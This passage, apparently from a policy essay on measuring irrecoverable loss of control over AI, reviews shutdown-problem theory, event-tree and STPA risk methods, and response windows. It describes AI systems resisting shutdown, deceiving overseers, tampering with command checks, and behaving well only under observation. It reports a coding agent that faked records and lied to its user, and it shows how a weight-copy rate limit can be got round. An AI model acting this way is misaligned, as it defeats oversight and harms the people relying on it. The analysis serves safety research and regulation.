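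Choosing a more visible event doesn't solve this. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) gives AI's displacement of human labour as the event on the path to gradual loss of control, but that could take decades. It also describes small disruptions that weaken society until a critical event sets off a catastrophe. That event could be dated, but it would come too late for an intermediate metric. Analysts also couldn't just add up small losses of autonomy. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which examines how people are disempowered in everyday use of AI models, treats gradual disempowerment as more permanent and structural.

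The decline of a society's control can therefore be counted in principle, but it might happen once or never, so frequency is a poor measure of it. A government would do better to estimate the chance that it happens by a given year and to track whether that chance is rising.

### Who should use which level

A company that runs AI agents in its own business mostly needs to know whether it can control the copies it is running. It can rehearse stopping them repeatedly and count how often its staff fail, so it could have data within weeks. It has little influence over the weights and usually cannot know where else they are.

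A developer that keeps its weights private should measure control of the weights, since it knows best where the copies are and who can reach them. But a regulator with its own inspectors, rather than the developer, should judge whether the developer still governs its own systems. If the developer's oversight had failed in the way described above, any reassuring reports might come from those systems. The regulator also needs a figure for the weights that covers all developers and applies the floor H. This figure is the closest AI equivalent of large early release frequency.

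Only a government can take responsibility for society as a whole, and it also has to act when weights have spread beyond any one developer's control. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone notices. They recommend that governments track computing resources better, which would help show where escaped copies could be running.

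## Does it matter whether people cannot or will not shut the system down?

Under the definition used so far, control depends on whether people have a workable plan, not on whether they would carry it out. If a hospital group could switch off a faulty scheduling system but never does because its managers fear the disruption, the metric does not count this as a loss of control.

A system can keep running because no available action would stop it, or because an action would work but nobody with the authority to take it does so. In the second case, the people in charge may depend on the system or profit from it, fear that a rival will overtake them, believe its output, or have decided after careful thought to let it continue.

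| | People in charge would act | People in charge would not act |
|---|---|---|
| A permitted action would work | Control kept: a company withdraws a faulty agent | Unwillingness: the company keeps the agent because customers like it |
| No permitted action would work | Inability: a developer hunts for escaped copies and fails | Both: nobody looks for copies that nobody could find |

When both apply, people may go on believing that they could stop the system, because they never try.

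Whether people "cannot" or "will not" shut a system down depends partly on the cost ceiling C. In the earlier example of escaped copies, people could have shut down most large data centres, and this would probably have worked, but the cost would have exceeded the ceiling. The case counts as "cannot" because whoever set the ceiling decided in advance that people shouldn't have to bear that cost. With a higher ceiling, the same refusal would count as "will not".

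### Why a system might resist shutdown

People can lose the ability to stop a system that does nothing to resist, as when a developer publishes the weights. Resistance would make recovery harder, though. Researchers have theorized that a system built to pursue a goal might resist shutdown even if nobody gave it a wish to survive, because it usually can't reach its goal while it is off.

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) calls a system corrigible if it tolerates or assists correction, doesn't deceive or manipulate its programmers, tends to repair or report broken safety measures, and preserves people's ability to shut it down. The paper studies a small part of corrigibility: how to design a system that shuts down when someone presses a button but has no reason to block the button or press it itself. The designers of the imagined system assign each outcome a number,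 called its utility. The system always picks the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

The designers have to decide how much utility to assign to shutting down. In an invented example, running normally is worth 10 and there is a 50% chance that someone presses the shutdown button. If shutting down is worth 2, leaving the button alone gives an average of 6, while disabling it gives 9, assuming that doing so reduces utility by 1. If shutting down is worth 20, leaving the button alone gives an average of 15, but pressing it gives 20. A system that couldn't reach the button might then do something harmful to make people press it. The system has no reason to interfere only when shutting down is worth about 10.

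The value of running normally changes as the system acts and learns, so the value of shutting down has to change with it. A technique called utility indifference does this by adding a correction to the utility of shutting down. For each action a, the correction is

f(a) = E[U_N | button not pressed; a] − E[U_S | button pressed; a],

where E is an expected value, U_N is the utility of normal operation and U_S is the original utility of shutting down. The system then expects the same utility whether or not anyone presses the button.

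But the system plans as if nobody will ever press the button, so it won't make even a tiny sacrifice to ensure that the programs and machines it builds can be shut down too. It may also arrange for the button to be pressed when its luck is bad. Soares and colleagues imagine a system that gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. The system values watching the toss at 5. It values building a small arm that presses the button on tails at 10, because its calculation includes only the cases where the button stays unpressed, and those are now all heads.

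None of this applies to a system too limited to generate plans for interfering with its button. If interfering has a large enough downside for the system, the value it assigns to shutting down only needs to be roughly correct. The argument also assumes that the system maximises expected utility, and Soares and colleagues suggest that a solution may require giving up that assumption.

### Systems that are unsure what people want

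*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) explores making the system uncertain about its own objective. A robot tries to do what is best for a human but doesn't know exactly what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off.

Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that the action is worth +10 to the human and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. These numbers are again invented. Its options are then worth

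- acting at once: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2
- switching itself off: 0
- waiting: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

A human who always chooses correctly blocks the robot's action only when it would do harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting for such a human to decide is therefore never worse than the alternatives, and that it is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could either help or do harm.

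The result weakens once people make mistakes. If the human chooses wrongly with probability e, whether the action is good or bad, waiting is worth 6 − 10e, so waiting is better than acting only if e is below 0.4. If the robot is 95% sure that the action is good, acting is worth 9 and waiting is worth 9.5 − 10e, so the robot will bypass the human if e is above 0.05. A robot that is certain would bypass anyone who might wrongly stop it. Sometimes that is the right design. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch.

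Even if the human is perfectly rational, a system that knows things the human doesn't, and vice versa, may act without giving them a chance to stop it. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant that has code for deleting files. The assistant knows whether the code suits the old or the new version of the operating system, but only the human knows which version the computer runs. On the old version, the human would refuse all code, including code that would work, because they can't tell which kind it is and the wrong kind crashes the machine. If the assistant always asks first, the average payoff is 1. If it runs old-style code without asking and asks only about new-style code, the average payoff is 1.75. The human also benefits from the higher payoff, but can no longer refuse old-style code.

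Mistakes by the designers can have the same effect. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows that errors in the specified reward can remove the incentive to obey a shutdown command. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, adds that a system might not value learning what people want, or might doubt that it would learn this correctly. Soares and colleagues had raised a related objection, using the example of a system told to maximise people's inner satisfaction but unsure what produces it. Such a system would investigate which drugs work best, but would still resist anyone who tried to turn it off to stop it drugging people, because it is uncertain about how to produce satisfaction, not about whether that is the right goal.

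### Thornley's theorems and the case against them

Both of these models rely on expected utility. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) proves three theorems that apply more widely. They are about a system's preferences, which here means only how it chooses.

The first theorem shows that, under certain conditions, a system that prefers the outcome in which it keeps running will try to prevent people from pressing its shutdown button, and one that prefers the outcome in which it shuts down will try to get the button pressed. These conditions include that the system thinks at least one step ahead and that, all else equal, it doesn't care whether it has tampered with the button.

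Thornley's second theorem suggests that useful systems will usually have a preference about being shut down. For example, a system might discover between zero and five facts in either a short run or a long one, which gives 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one. If it is indifferent between three facts in a short run and three in a long one, it must prefer four facts in a long run to three in a short one, because it prefers more facts to fewer. It can therefore be indifferent between each short run and at most one long run, so it has a preference in at least 30 of the 36 pairs. The argument assumes completeness, which means that the system can rank any two outcomes or treat them as equally good.

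The third theorem concerns patience. A system patient enough to choose 101 facts at the next step over 50 now may give up the 50 to prevent a shutdown and find the 101. More patient systems would give up more, which is a problem because patience also makes a system useful.

To escape the theorems, a designer has to break at least one of their conditions. Thornley thinks that training a system to dislike tampering with its button would not be reliable enough, because the dislike might cover only the methods seen in training, or be outweighed when the system has a lot to gain. Dropping the completeness condition might work better. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, describes an experiment in which Cullen and colleagues trained agents in simple grid games to have no preference between runs of different lengths. Such an agent has no reason to resist shutdown to get a longer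 run, but it also has no reason to choose a longer run when that would be useful. In Thorstad's example, an agent that could extend its game from two steps to five and collect more coins does so only about half the time, however many coins it could gain.

Thorstad also argues that Thornley's theorems describe a system that nobody has asked to stop. A dog may want to eat something from the pavement and still drop it when told to. Similarly, an urgent request to stop gives a system evidence that continuing would be harmful, and a system that cares about people's wishes wouldn't be indifferent to defying them. This is a good objection to reading the theorems as a forecast, but it relies on the system treating people's judgement as good evidence. The off-switch game shows how that can fail when a system is nearly certain or thinks people are likely to be wrong.

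These results identify properties that could lower R(t), but they don't give the probability that a real system would resist. A system with those properties would still need the skill and access to resist. Tests are needed to determine whether current systems have either.

### People who could stop a system but don't

People may be unwilling to shut down a system even when they can, and a mild case is well documented. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it said that it would shut down an older model, GPT-4o. Users protested. Within days, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that paying customers could keep the model and that the company would watch how many used it before deciding when to retire it, according to Fortune (2026). Some subscribers had asked for more time to move their work to other models, according to OpenAI (2026). The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and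 three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) reports that some users had also grown attached to GPT-4o, which was known for its people-pleasing responses.

OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from most ChatGPT accounts on 13 February 2026, when only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day. People protested again, but this time the company went ahead. Some business customers kept access until April, and outside developers could still build the model into their own software.

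OpenAI could have ended the service at any point in those six months, about twice the 90-day deadline in the earlier example. But it was replacing a product, not responding to an emergency, so the delay is weak evidence of how the company would treat a model it believed to be dangerous. The episode is better evidence that a company can postpone a shutdown because customers depend on the system, and can go ahead once they depend on it less.

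A considered decision to delegate is harder to classify. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026), published in November by the news site Axios, described a view said to be common inside the AI developer Anthropic. According to unnamed sources, some employees believed that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to AI systems far more intelligent than people. They reasoned that once AI can prevent disasters or cure diseases better than anyone, keeping control from it becomes irrational or even unethical. Mills also cited a February interview in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, spoke of turning "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. Amodei had said elsewhere that people would often want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

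Anthropic's spokesperson told Axios that Amodei had often argued for human control, and that the company trains its model Claude not to undermine human oversight. Executives at rival companies had defended human control without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang of Meta rejected a "handover" of society to AI, and Altman said he wanted people to have agency over the future.

Amodei answered the same day. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026, Newsweek) quotes him as calling it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that AI should stay subject to "legitimate democratic processes". According to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026), he opposed letting AI govern but thought that giving it more freedom in tasks such as driving or designing a cancer drug was clearly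 desirable in many cases. The Straits Times noted in *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) that he did not address his earlier remarks.

Both sides, then, say publicly that they want people to go on governing. They argued mainly about what to delegate, but the metric depends more on whether people could take back a decision they had delegated. A city that lets AI run its traffic lights, but keeps staff who can run them by hand, has not lost control. If those staff retire and nobody replaces them, the city may go from being unwilling to switch the system off to being unable to do so without intolerable disruption, even though nobody chose that outcome.

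### Whether the metric should count unwillingness

People harmed by an AI system are no better off if its owner could have stopped it, and most of them would have had no say in the matter. Likewise, a large early release from a reactor counts whether the operators misread a gauge or kept the plant running to sell more electricity, since the people downwind receive the same dose either way. Under a metric that ignored unwillingness to shut a system down, a developer would also get full credit for an off switch it would never use.

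The nuclear precedent is less clear than this suggests, because the NRC's 1986 policy left sabotage out of the risk calculations. Intentions have therefore affected which events the risk estimate counts. A board's decision to knowingly keep a profitable system running is not sabotage, but it is also not much like an equipment failure such as a broken pump.

There are two main objections to counting unwillingness as irrecoverable loss of control. First, people can change their minds, as happened with GPT-4o, and it seems odd to call a state irrecoverable if they can leave it whenever they choose. Second, the risk estimate would depend on politics. An analyst would have to forecast elections, court rulings and share prices, and the estimate might double after a change of government even if no AI system had changed. If a parliament had openly decided to let AI run a public service, the analyst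 would also be recording a democratic choice as an accident.

Soares and colleagues list psychological manipulation of the programmers among the ways a system might keep its shutdown button from being pressed. People who leave a system running because it deceived them about what it is doing would have stopped it had they known the truth. That is closer to inability than to unwillingness, and the metric should count it as inability, though reviewers may struggle to tell deception from a good argument.

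It is probably best to report two figures, one for cases in which people cannot shut the system down and one for cases in which they could but will not. Suppose that 1,000 developer-years would produce two states in which no permitted plan has a reasonable chance of working, and six in which a plan would work but nobody in authority would use it before the deadline. These numbers are invented, and estimating the second would require a way to predict how often people fail to act. A single rate of eight per 1,000 would not show that three-quarters of the cases come from decisions. Better tracking of copies might reduce the first figure but would do little about the second, which might instead require a law that obliges developers to stop a system under stated conditions. Cases in which people both cannot and will not shut the system down belong in the first figure, because a change of mind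 would not end them.

A regulator could then limit the inability figure, which the condition R(t) < p already captures, and publish the unwillingness figure beside it, along with how long those cases last. But a developer could meet the limit while the public remained exposed to systems that nobody was willing to stop. Anyone using the metric to estimate deaths or other lasting harm would therefore have to add the two figures together.

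## How does it differ from deploying a misaligned system, and which comes first?

Instead of limiting losses of control, a regulator could limit misaligned deployment, an earlier event in which a developer puts into use a system whose aims differ from those the developer intended. Either event can happen without the other, because misaligned deployment depends on the system's aims, while irrecoverable loss of control depends on whether people can still regain control. The two are easy to treat as one risk because the first leads to the second in the most familiar scenario.

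### Each can happen alone

A developer can deploy a misaligned system, notice the problem and correct it. OpenAI arguably did this when it withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o.

People can also lose control without anyone deploying a misaligned system. A system might escape during testing, before deployment. A thief might copy the weights of a model that behaves exactly as intended and run them where the developer can't reach. A program with no aims could have a bug that makes it keep renting servers and starting new instances faster than its operators can shut them down. A city can come to depend so heavily on a well-behaved system that switching it off would cost more than the ceiling C allows.

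Barrett and colleagues describe a stranger case, in which a system understands its designers' goals better than its operator does. It refuses a command because it recognises that obeying would create a danger. The refusal may be right, but if nobody can override it, people have lost control of a system that has the intended aims, and the system could be wrong about the danger next time.

### Which comes first

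In the familiar scenario, a developer deploys a misaligned system before humans lose control of it. Barrett and colleagues describe a system that recognises when people are testing it, behaves well until it is deployed, and pursues its own aims once they are unlikely to catch it. After deployment, the developer can still notice and respond until the loss of control becomes irrecoverable.

The order reverses if a thief steals a harmless model and later retrains it to do damage. In that case, the developer loses control of the weights before anyone deploys a misaligned version.

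People might also lose the ability to correct a system before anyone could know whether it needs correcting. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) describes an imaginary AI company that lets an AI agent write much of its code. The agent reads the existing code before each task, and that code gradually comes to include its own work. After some months, the company's tests and documentation increasingly reflect the agent's judgement. If the agent has a systematic bias, the tests meant to reveal it may have the same bias.

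The company might find out much later that the agent was aligned, or that it was misaligned and nobody can undo its work. A count of misaligned deployments would exclude the agent in the first case and include it only after the discovery in the second. All of this could happen before any public release, so the count would have to include systems that developers use internally.

### An event tree with invented numbers

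An event tree can put the two events into one calculation. Every number in this one is invented.

A developer deploys a misaligned system 0.1 times a year, or once a decade. One such system in ten tries to leave human control, for example by copying its weights to outside machines. To recover, the developer has to detect the attempt in time (probability 0.9), someone has to order a halt (0.9), and the halt has to work (0.95). Each probability assumes that the steps before it succeeded. Recovery therefore succeeds with probability

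0.9 × 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.7695

and fails with probability 0.23.

| What follows the misaligned deployment | Calculation | Frequency per developer-year |
|---|---|---|
| The system never tries to leave | 0.1 × 0.9 | 0.09 |
| The system tries, and people halt it | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.7695 | 0.0077 |
| Nobody detects the attempt in time | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 | 0.0010 |
| People detect it, but nobody orders a halt | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1 | 0.0009 |
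| Someone orders a halt, but it fails | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.05 | 0.0004 |

The last three rows add up to 0.0023 irrecoverable losses per developer-year. Suppose escapes during testing, thefts, malfunctions and growing dependence together add another 0.001. The total is then 0.0033, or about one loss every 300 developer-years.

The tree treats each failure as final, which is a simplification. People might still track down the copies a week later, so a branch should count as an irrecoverable loss only if R(t), the chance that the best permitted plan succeeds, has fallen below the standard p. If nobody orders a halt but the system is still running on machines the developer could switch off, the case belongs in the separate figure for unwillingness.

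### What each count leaves out

In this example, about 98% of misaligned deployments end without an irrecoverable loss, and 30% of irrecoverable losses involve no misaligned deployment. The two counts also fall in response to different improvements.

| Change | Misaligned deployments per developer-year | Irrecoverable losses per developer-year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.0033 |
| The developer halves its misaligned deployments | 0.05 | 0.0022 |
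| Recovery fails 5% of the time instead of 23% | 0.1 | 0.0015 |
| The developer closes every other route | 0.1 | 0.0023 |

A developer judged only on misaligned deployments would get no credit for better recovery or stronger protection against theft. In this example, better recovery does the most good, but it requires more than a better off switch. Even if every halt worked, recovery would still fail 19% of the time, so the developer would also have to improve detection and the decision to halt.

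Evidence about misaligned deployments would build up much sooner because they would happen more often. Ten developers like this one would together have about one misaligned deployment a year, but only one irrecoverable loss in 30 years. The higher frequency helps only if people can recognise a misaligned system, and a system that hides its aims would not appear in the count.

A low frequency of losses can also be misleading, because it depends partly on the assumption that only one misaligned system in ten tries to leave. If half tried, the total would rise from 0.0033 to 0.0125, even if the number of misaligned deployments and the quality of the safeguards stayed the same. It would therefore help a regulator to track both misaligned deployments and losses of control.

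### Comparison with the limit on containment failure

Nuclear regulators want the probability of containment failure after core damage to stay below 0.1. Whether the hypothetical developer meets that standard depends on which AI event corresponds to core damage. If it is deploying a misaligned system, the conditional probability of irrecoverable loss is 0.1 × 0.23 = 0.023, well below the limit. If it is an attempt by the system to leave human control, the probability is 0.23, more than twice the limit.

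The second comparison is fairer because a damaged core always tests the containment, whereas a misaligned system tests people's ability to stop it only if it tries to leave. Getting below 0.1 on this basis would require each of the three recovery steps to succeed about 97% of the time.

The nuclear figure is an average. For one General Electric design, the NRC's *Advanced Boiling Water Reactor Containment Performance Criteria* quotes a goal of less than one in ten, weighted over the credible ways the core could be damaged. In AI, an average could hide the worst cases. If 95% of attempts came from clumsy systems, against which recovery fails 6% of the time, and 5% came from very capable ones, against which it fails 80% of the time, the average failure rate would be 9.7%. The developer would pass even though recovery would usually fail against the very capable systems.

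In addition to the average, the NRC has a second goal that, in the more likely severe accidents, the containment should hold for about 24 hours after core damage begins. An AI regulator could similarly require a developer to show that it could contain even its most capable system for a minimum time.

### When safeguards fail together

A developer would probably estimate the three recovery probabilities from drills, or from incidents with systems that weren't trying hard to escape. A capable misaligned system could lower all three at once. It could avoid detection by behaving normally whenever it suspected someone was watching. It could make people less likely to order a halt by explaining its actions persuasively. Carlucci and colleagues point out that when an agent submits code with an explanation attached, even a careful reviewer with plenty of time tends to check that the code matches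 the explanation, instead of judging the code independently. The system could also interfere with the halt itself. Barrett and colleagues describe a system that tampers with the check on who is giving commands and treats its real operator as an impostor.

If the three probabilities fell to 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, recovery would fail 79% of the time. The total frequency of irrecoverable loss would be 0.0089 per developer-year, 2.7 times the original estimate.

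The damage here comes from the lower probabilities, not from the links between the steps. Recovery needs all three steps, so if the original failures all fell on the same attempts, it would fail 10% of the time instead of 23%.

A shared weakness has the opposite effect on backups. Suppose the developer adds a second barrier that fails in one attempt out of ten. If the two barriers fail independently, both fail with probability 0.023. If the second fails only when the first has failed, that probability rises to 0.1, more than four times as high. An analyst therefore has to know whether the safeguards form a chain or back one another up before deciding how a shared weakness affects the result.

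Safeguards can weaken together without an intelligent opponent. In the imaginary company, one set of policies determines what the agent may do, how closely people review its code and what triggers an alarm. Carlucci and colleagues describe how each of these controls might loosen for sensible reasons. Staff grant exceptions to get work done, and they delete alarm rules that have never caught anything. The amount of code grows with no increase in the number of reviewers. The same pressures act on every safeguard, so a problem that gets past one becomes more likely to get past the rest. A new model can suddenly have a similar effect if the company's monitoring is still set up for the old one.

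### The objection to chains of events

In the event tree, people lose control through a sequence of separate steps. Engineers who use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), the control-loop method that Barrett and colleagues applied, think this approach leaves out many accidents, because people can also lose control when feedback fails.

An analyst using STPA first lists the losses to prevent and the dangerous states that could lead to them. The analyst then maps who controls what and how information gets back to the controllers. For each command, the analyst asks what would happen if it never came, came when it shouldn't, came at the wrong time or lasted for the wrong length of time. Finally, the analyst works out why any of these might happen.

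Carlucci and colleagues applied STPA to the imaginary company. One problem they identified is a command to stop an agent that arrives after the agent has done harm. The monitoring system may have worked but put its warning in a queue, or managers may have made the right decision through a procedure that took too long. Nothing has broken in either case. An event tree can allow for such delays, as the invented one does with the words "in time", but a single probability of 0.9 doesn't show where the delay comes from.

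The team also used a related method to look for gaps in the safety policies that AI companies publish. They found a named role with authority to expand the use of an AI system, but none with authority to restrict it. They caution that companies may have assigned that authority internally without publishing it. Even so, the gap is a reason to doubt the 0.9 for an order to halt. That figure is an estimate of human reliability and would need its own analysis.

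A gradual loss of control may have no clear event at which to start a tree. Barrett and colleagues explain that control systems often weaken as organisations grow complacent, until some event exposes several weaknesses at once. If an organisation then prevents only that event from recurring, the weaknesses remain.

*Engineering a Safer World* (2026), an essay by a former risk modeller at the UK's AI Security Institute, applies the ideas of Nancy Leveson, the engineer who developed STPA. It treats loss of control as a process that can reinforce itself. A controller has to understand what is happening, as well as sense, decide and act. The invented tree has no step for understanding, although people could easily receive a warning and misread it.

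The essay also points out that AI can affect every level of oversight above it, for example by influencing the laws that govern it or replacing the employees who would have reported a problem. The invented tree cannot represent these effects, because its probabilities stay fixed whatever the system has already done.

These are good reasons not to treat an event tree as a complete list of the ways to lose control, but much weaker reasons to abandon the end state. The essay allows that a final point of no return may follow a series of earlier breaches, and a metric can count the cases that reach that point, whatever path led there.

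STPA doesn't supply a frequency that a regulator could compare with a limit, either. Carlucci and colleagues give no likelihoods, because estimates based on public information would look more solid than they are. They worked from published documents and did not confirm that any of the problems occur in a real company. Their finding about loosening safeguards also comes from a method that assumes everyone is doing their best, so it doesn't cover a system that deliberately evades control. Barrett and colleagues analysed only a simple arrangement of one human controller and one process containing AI, and they leave open whether the approach would work for systems far more intelligent than people.

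### The reply from probabilistic risk assessment

Wisakanto and colleagues accept part of this objection. An engineer can estimate how often a power grid fails from the failure rates of its generators, transformers and breakers, but a neural network doesn't divide into such parts. So they build their chains from steps such as a system having a dangerous capability, someone misusing it, and harm resulting. Assessors estimate how likely each step is, given the ones before it, and record their evidence.

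Before relying on a test result, such as testers getting past a safety filter in 30% of attempts, an assessor would ask how closely the test resembled real use. Team members make separate estimates and compare their reasons when they disagree widely. They then report the highest estimate that still seems justified, to avoid underestimating the risk.

To handle dependence, Wisakanto and colleagues suggest Bayesian networks, which are diagrams in which each event's probability depends on the events that point to it. In the invented example, an analyst could link the system's capability to detection, the order to halt and the halt itself, so that greater capability would lower the probability of all three. Ordinary Bayesian networks can't contain loops, but an analyst can represent feedback by repeating the diagram for each successive month.

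This is a good answer in principle, but Wisakanto and colleagues list easier ways to build such networks as future work, along with methods for failures that affect several AI systems at once.

Their broad likelihood bands protect against false precision but lose some information. With bands a factor of ten wide, 0.0033 and 0.0089 both fall between one in 1,000 and one in 100, so the assessment would not show that the chance of recovery had dropped from 77% to 21%.

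The two approaches work better together than alone. STPA can reveal routes and shared weaknesses missing from an event tree, and a probabilistic assessment can then estimate how much each one matters, where evidence allows.

### What to check in a published estimate

That evidence is scarce. Carlucci and colleagues note that analysts who estimate the risk of AI-assisted cyberattacks can draw on a standard catalogue of attack steps and decades of data about attackers. Loss of control has no agreed set of steps and no past catastrophes to count, and tests of how AI systems tend to behave are still immature.

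Readers of a fault-tree or event-tree estimate of this risk should therefore look at its inputs before its result. Records of how often operators failed to stop an agent in realistic drills are better evidence than an expert's guess, and a guess about the right quantity is better than a number taken from another question, such as the chance of human extinction. It also matters whether the analyst assumed that safeguards fail independently.

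A narrow uncertainty range does not guarantee a good estimate. Analysts often run a simulation thousands of times, drawing each input at random from a plausible range, but this adds no evidence about the inputs. Suppose there are nine routes to loss of control, each with an estimated probability of 1%, give or take half a percentage point. If the errors are unrelated, they partly cancel out, and the total is 9%, give or take 1.5 points. If all nine estimates rest on the same mistaken belief, the total could just as easily be off by 4.5 points. A simulation that draws each input independently will produce the narrower range in both cases.

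An estimate with weak inputs can still help a developer see which assumption matters most, but a regulator shouldn't use it to decide whether the developer has met a limit.

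## How much time would people have to respond?

The invented event tree assigned a 0.9 probability to developers detecting an escape attempt "in time", but didn't specify how much time they had. Nuclear analysts have to be more specific because, under flexRISK's definition, whether a large release counts as early depends on how long it takes to protect people living nearby.

They therefore estimate how long an evacuation would take. American reactor operators prepare these estimates for the area within about ten miles of a plant, for different times of day and weather. Suppose, with invented numbers, that officials take one hour to decide and issue a warning, households take two hours to leave home, and driving out of the area takes three hours. A release seven hours after the operators declare an emergency is then late, because the last cars left the area an hour earlier. If a snowstorm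 doubles the driving time, the evacuation takes nine hours and the same release is early. If such storms affect one day in twenty, 5% of these releases count towards the large early release frequency.

### Time needed and time available

For an AI system, the response window is the time between the first detectable sign of trouble and the point after which recovery fails. Within it, people have to notice the sign, decide what to do and carry out the decision. If W is the length of the window, they are too late when

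T(detect) + T(decide) + T(carry out) > W.

Nobody knows either side of this inequality in advance, so an analyst needs the probability that the left side exceeds the right. Both the formula and the definition of irrecoverable loss are new, and they are consistent with each other. If people are still deciding when the window closes, R(t) falls below p, and they can no longer stop a system they could have stopped earlier.

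Suppose that detection takes 12 hours on average, the decision 6 hours and carrying it out 2 hours, while the window lasts 48 hours on average. These numbers are invented too. Suppose also that the four times are independent and that each follows an exponential distribution, in which most values fall below the average and a few lie far above it. The chance that a step averaging d hours finishes before a window averaging w hours closes is then w ÷ (w + d). An exponential window that is still open has the same expected time left as a new one, so the chances for the three steps multiply:

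48/60 × 48/54 × 48/50 = 0.68.

People are therefore too late 32% of the time, even though on average they need 20 hours and have 48. Comparing only the averages would have missed the cases in which the response is slow and the window is short.

| Change to the example | Chance that people are too late |
|---|---|
| None | 32% |
| Carrying out the decision takes 1 hour instead of 2 | 30% |
| The decision takes 3 hours instead of 6 | 28% |
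| Detection takes 6 hours instead of 12 | 24% |
| The window lasts 96 hours instead of 48 | 18% |
| Detection takes 20 hours and the window lasts 12 | 79% |

Doubling the window helps as much as halving the time each of the three steps takes. The last row represents a more capable system, which conceals its activity and also acts faster.

### How long it takes to copy the weights

Data transfer speed sometimes determines how long people have to respond. Suppose an AI system is copying its weights, which fill one terabyte (8 × 10¹² bits), to an outside computer. At one gigabit per second, the copy takes 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours. At one megabyte per second, it takes a million seconds, or about 11.6 days. A developer could therefore make the window 125 times as long by limiting how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. With the response times in the example, and if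 the copying is detectable from the start, people would be too late to interrupt the fast copy 99% of the time but would almost never be too late to interrupt the slow one.

In practice, a limit would give people less time than this. If ten groups of machines each had their own one-megabyte limit, the system could send a different part of the file from each and finish in 28 hours. Even under a single limit, it could store each weight less precisely, in 4 bits instead of 16, which would shrink the file to a quarter of its size and cut the copying time to 2.9 days. The limit also wouldn't stop an employee from carrying the file out on a hard drive.

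A slow copy is also harder to notice, because a low rate of data transfer looks more like ordinary traffic. If detection took ten days on average instead of 12 hours, people would be too late to stop the slow copy about a third of the time. The developer should therefore track the total amount of data that has left, as well as the transfer speed.

The chance to stop the copying ends before the copying finishes, because cutting the connection takes time. If it takes an hour, an order given in the last hour comes too late, even though no complete copy exists elsewhere yet. Recovery may still be possible after the copying finishes, because a cloud company might find the copy and delete it. A group that includes cloud companies therefore has longer to respond than the developer alone.

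### Sudden losses

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) warns that some losses of control could happen faster than people can make decisions. One remedy is a circuit-breaker, an automatic control that people install beforehand, like the rules that halt stock trading or the emergency shutdown of a reactor. It cuts decision time almost to zero because people have already made the decision.

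Gruetzemacher recommends circuit-breakers for accidental losses, such as when many AI systems interact too fast for anyone to supervise. The paper recommends escalation against a system that deliberately resists, because an intelligent opponent adapts to whatever people do. People would first watch the system more closely and isolate particular machines, then shut down networks and data centres, and cut the power as a last resort. These steps would need proper authorisation.

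That is a good argument against relying on a fixed response alone. But a system that resists may also leave people the least time to respond, and decisions under this plan would be slowest for such a system. A developer could combine the two approaches by cutting outgoing connections automatically, then having people decide on anything more drastic.

People only have to contain the system within the window, and can take longer to eliminate the threat. Gruetzemacher separates the two steps and accepts that a contained system may survive for a while. People must not lift containment too soon, though, because dormant copies could start up again.

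### Gradual losses

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues think that people are more likely to lose control gradually, as AI systems gain influence over the economy, social life and decisions. People might then have years to respond, but that time could run out before they noticed anything wrong. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *An AI Loss of Control “Warning Shot”* (2026), an interview about the paper, Tkeshelashvili calls this the most dangerous scenario. A circuit-breaker would be little help, because it needs a measurement to trip it, and it is hard to say what to measure in a slow decline of human influence.

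The interview also borrows Hemingway's line about going bankrupt, "Gradually, and then suddenly." An incident that unfolds this way has two possible response windows. For example, a company might grant its AI agents a little more access every month for two years, and it could easily reverse course in any of those months. Then one night an agent uses the access to copy its weights to an outside server, which takes 2.2 hours. The window is about two hours if measured from that night, but two years if measured from the first careless permission. Any estimate of the response window should therefore specify which sign it is measured from.

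### Warning signs

Intelligence agencies have long experience with choosing such signs. During the Cold War, American analysts developed a method called indications and warning to anticipate missile launches and troop movements. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues apply it to AI. They call a behaviour worth watching for an "indicator" and a documented case of it an "indication". Their seven indicators are

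- scheming, or secretly pursuing other aims while appearing aligned
- manipulating people
- deceiving people
- resisting shutdown or correction
- acquiring resources without permission
- competently pursuing a wrong goal learned in training
- drifting away from safe behaviour over time.

Acquiring resources is probably the most useful warning sign, because it can show up as unexpected network connections or unusual requests for access. A system that schemes well would leave much less evidence. Deception can also slow recovery after people notice a problem. In the case of the wiped database, the coding agent created more than 4,000 fake user records and falsely told its user that the old data could not be restored, which delayed the repair.

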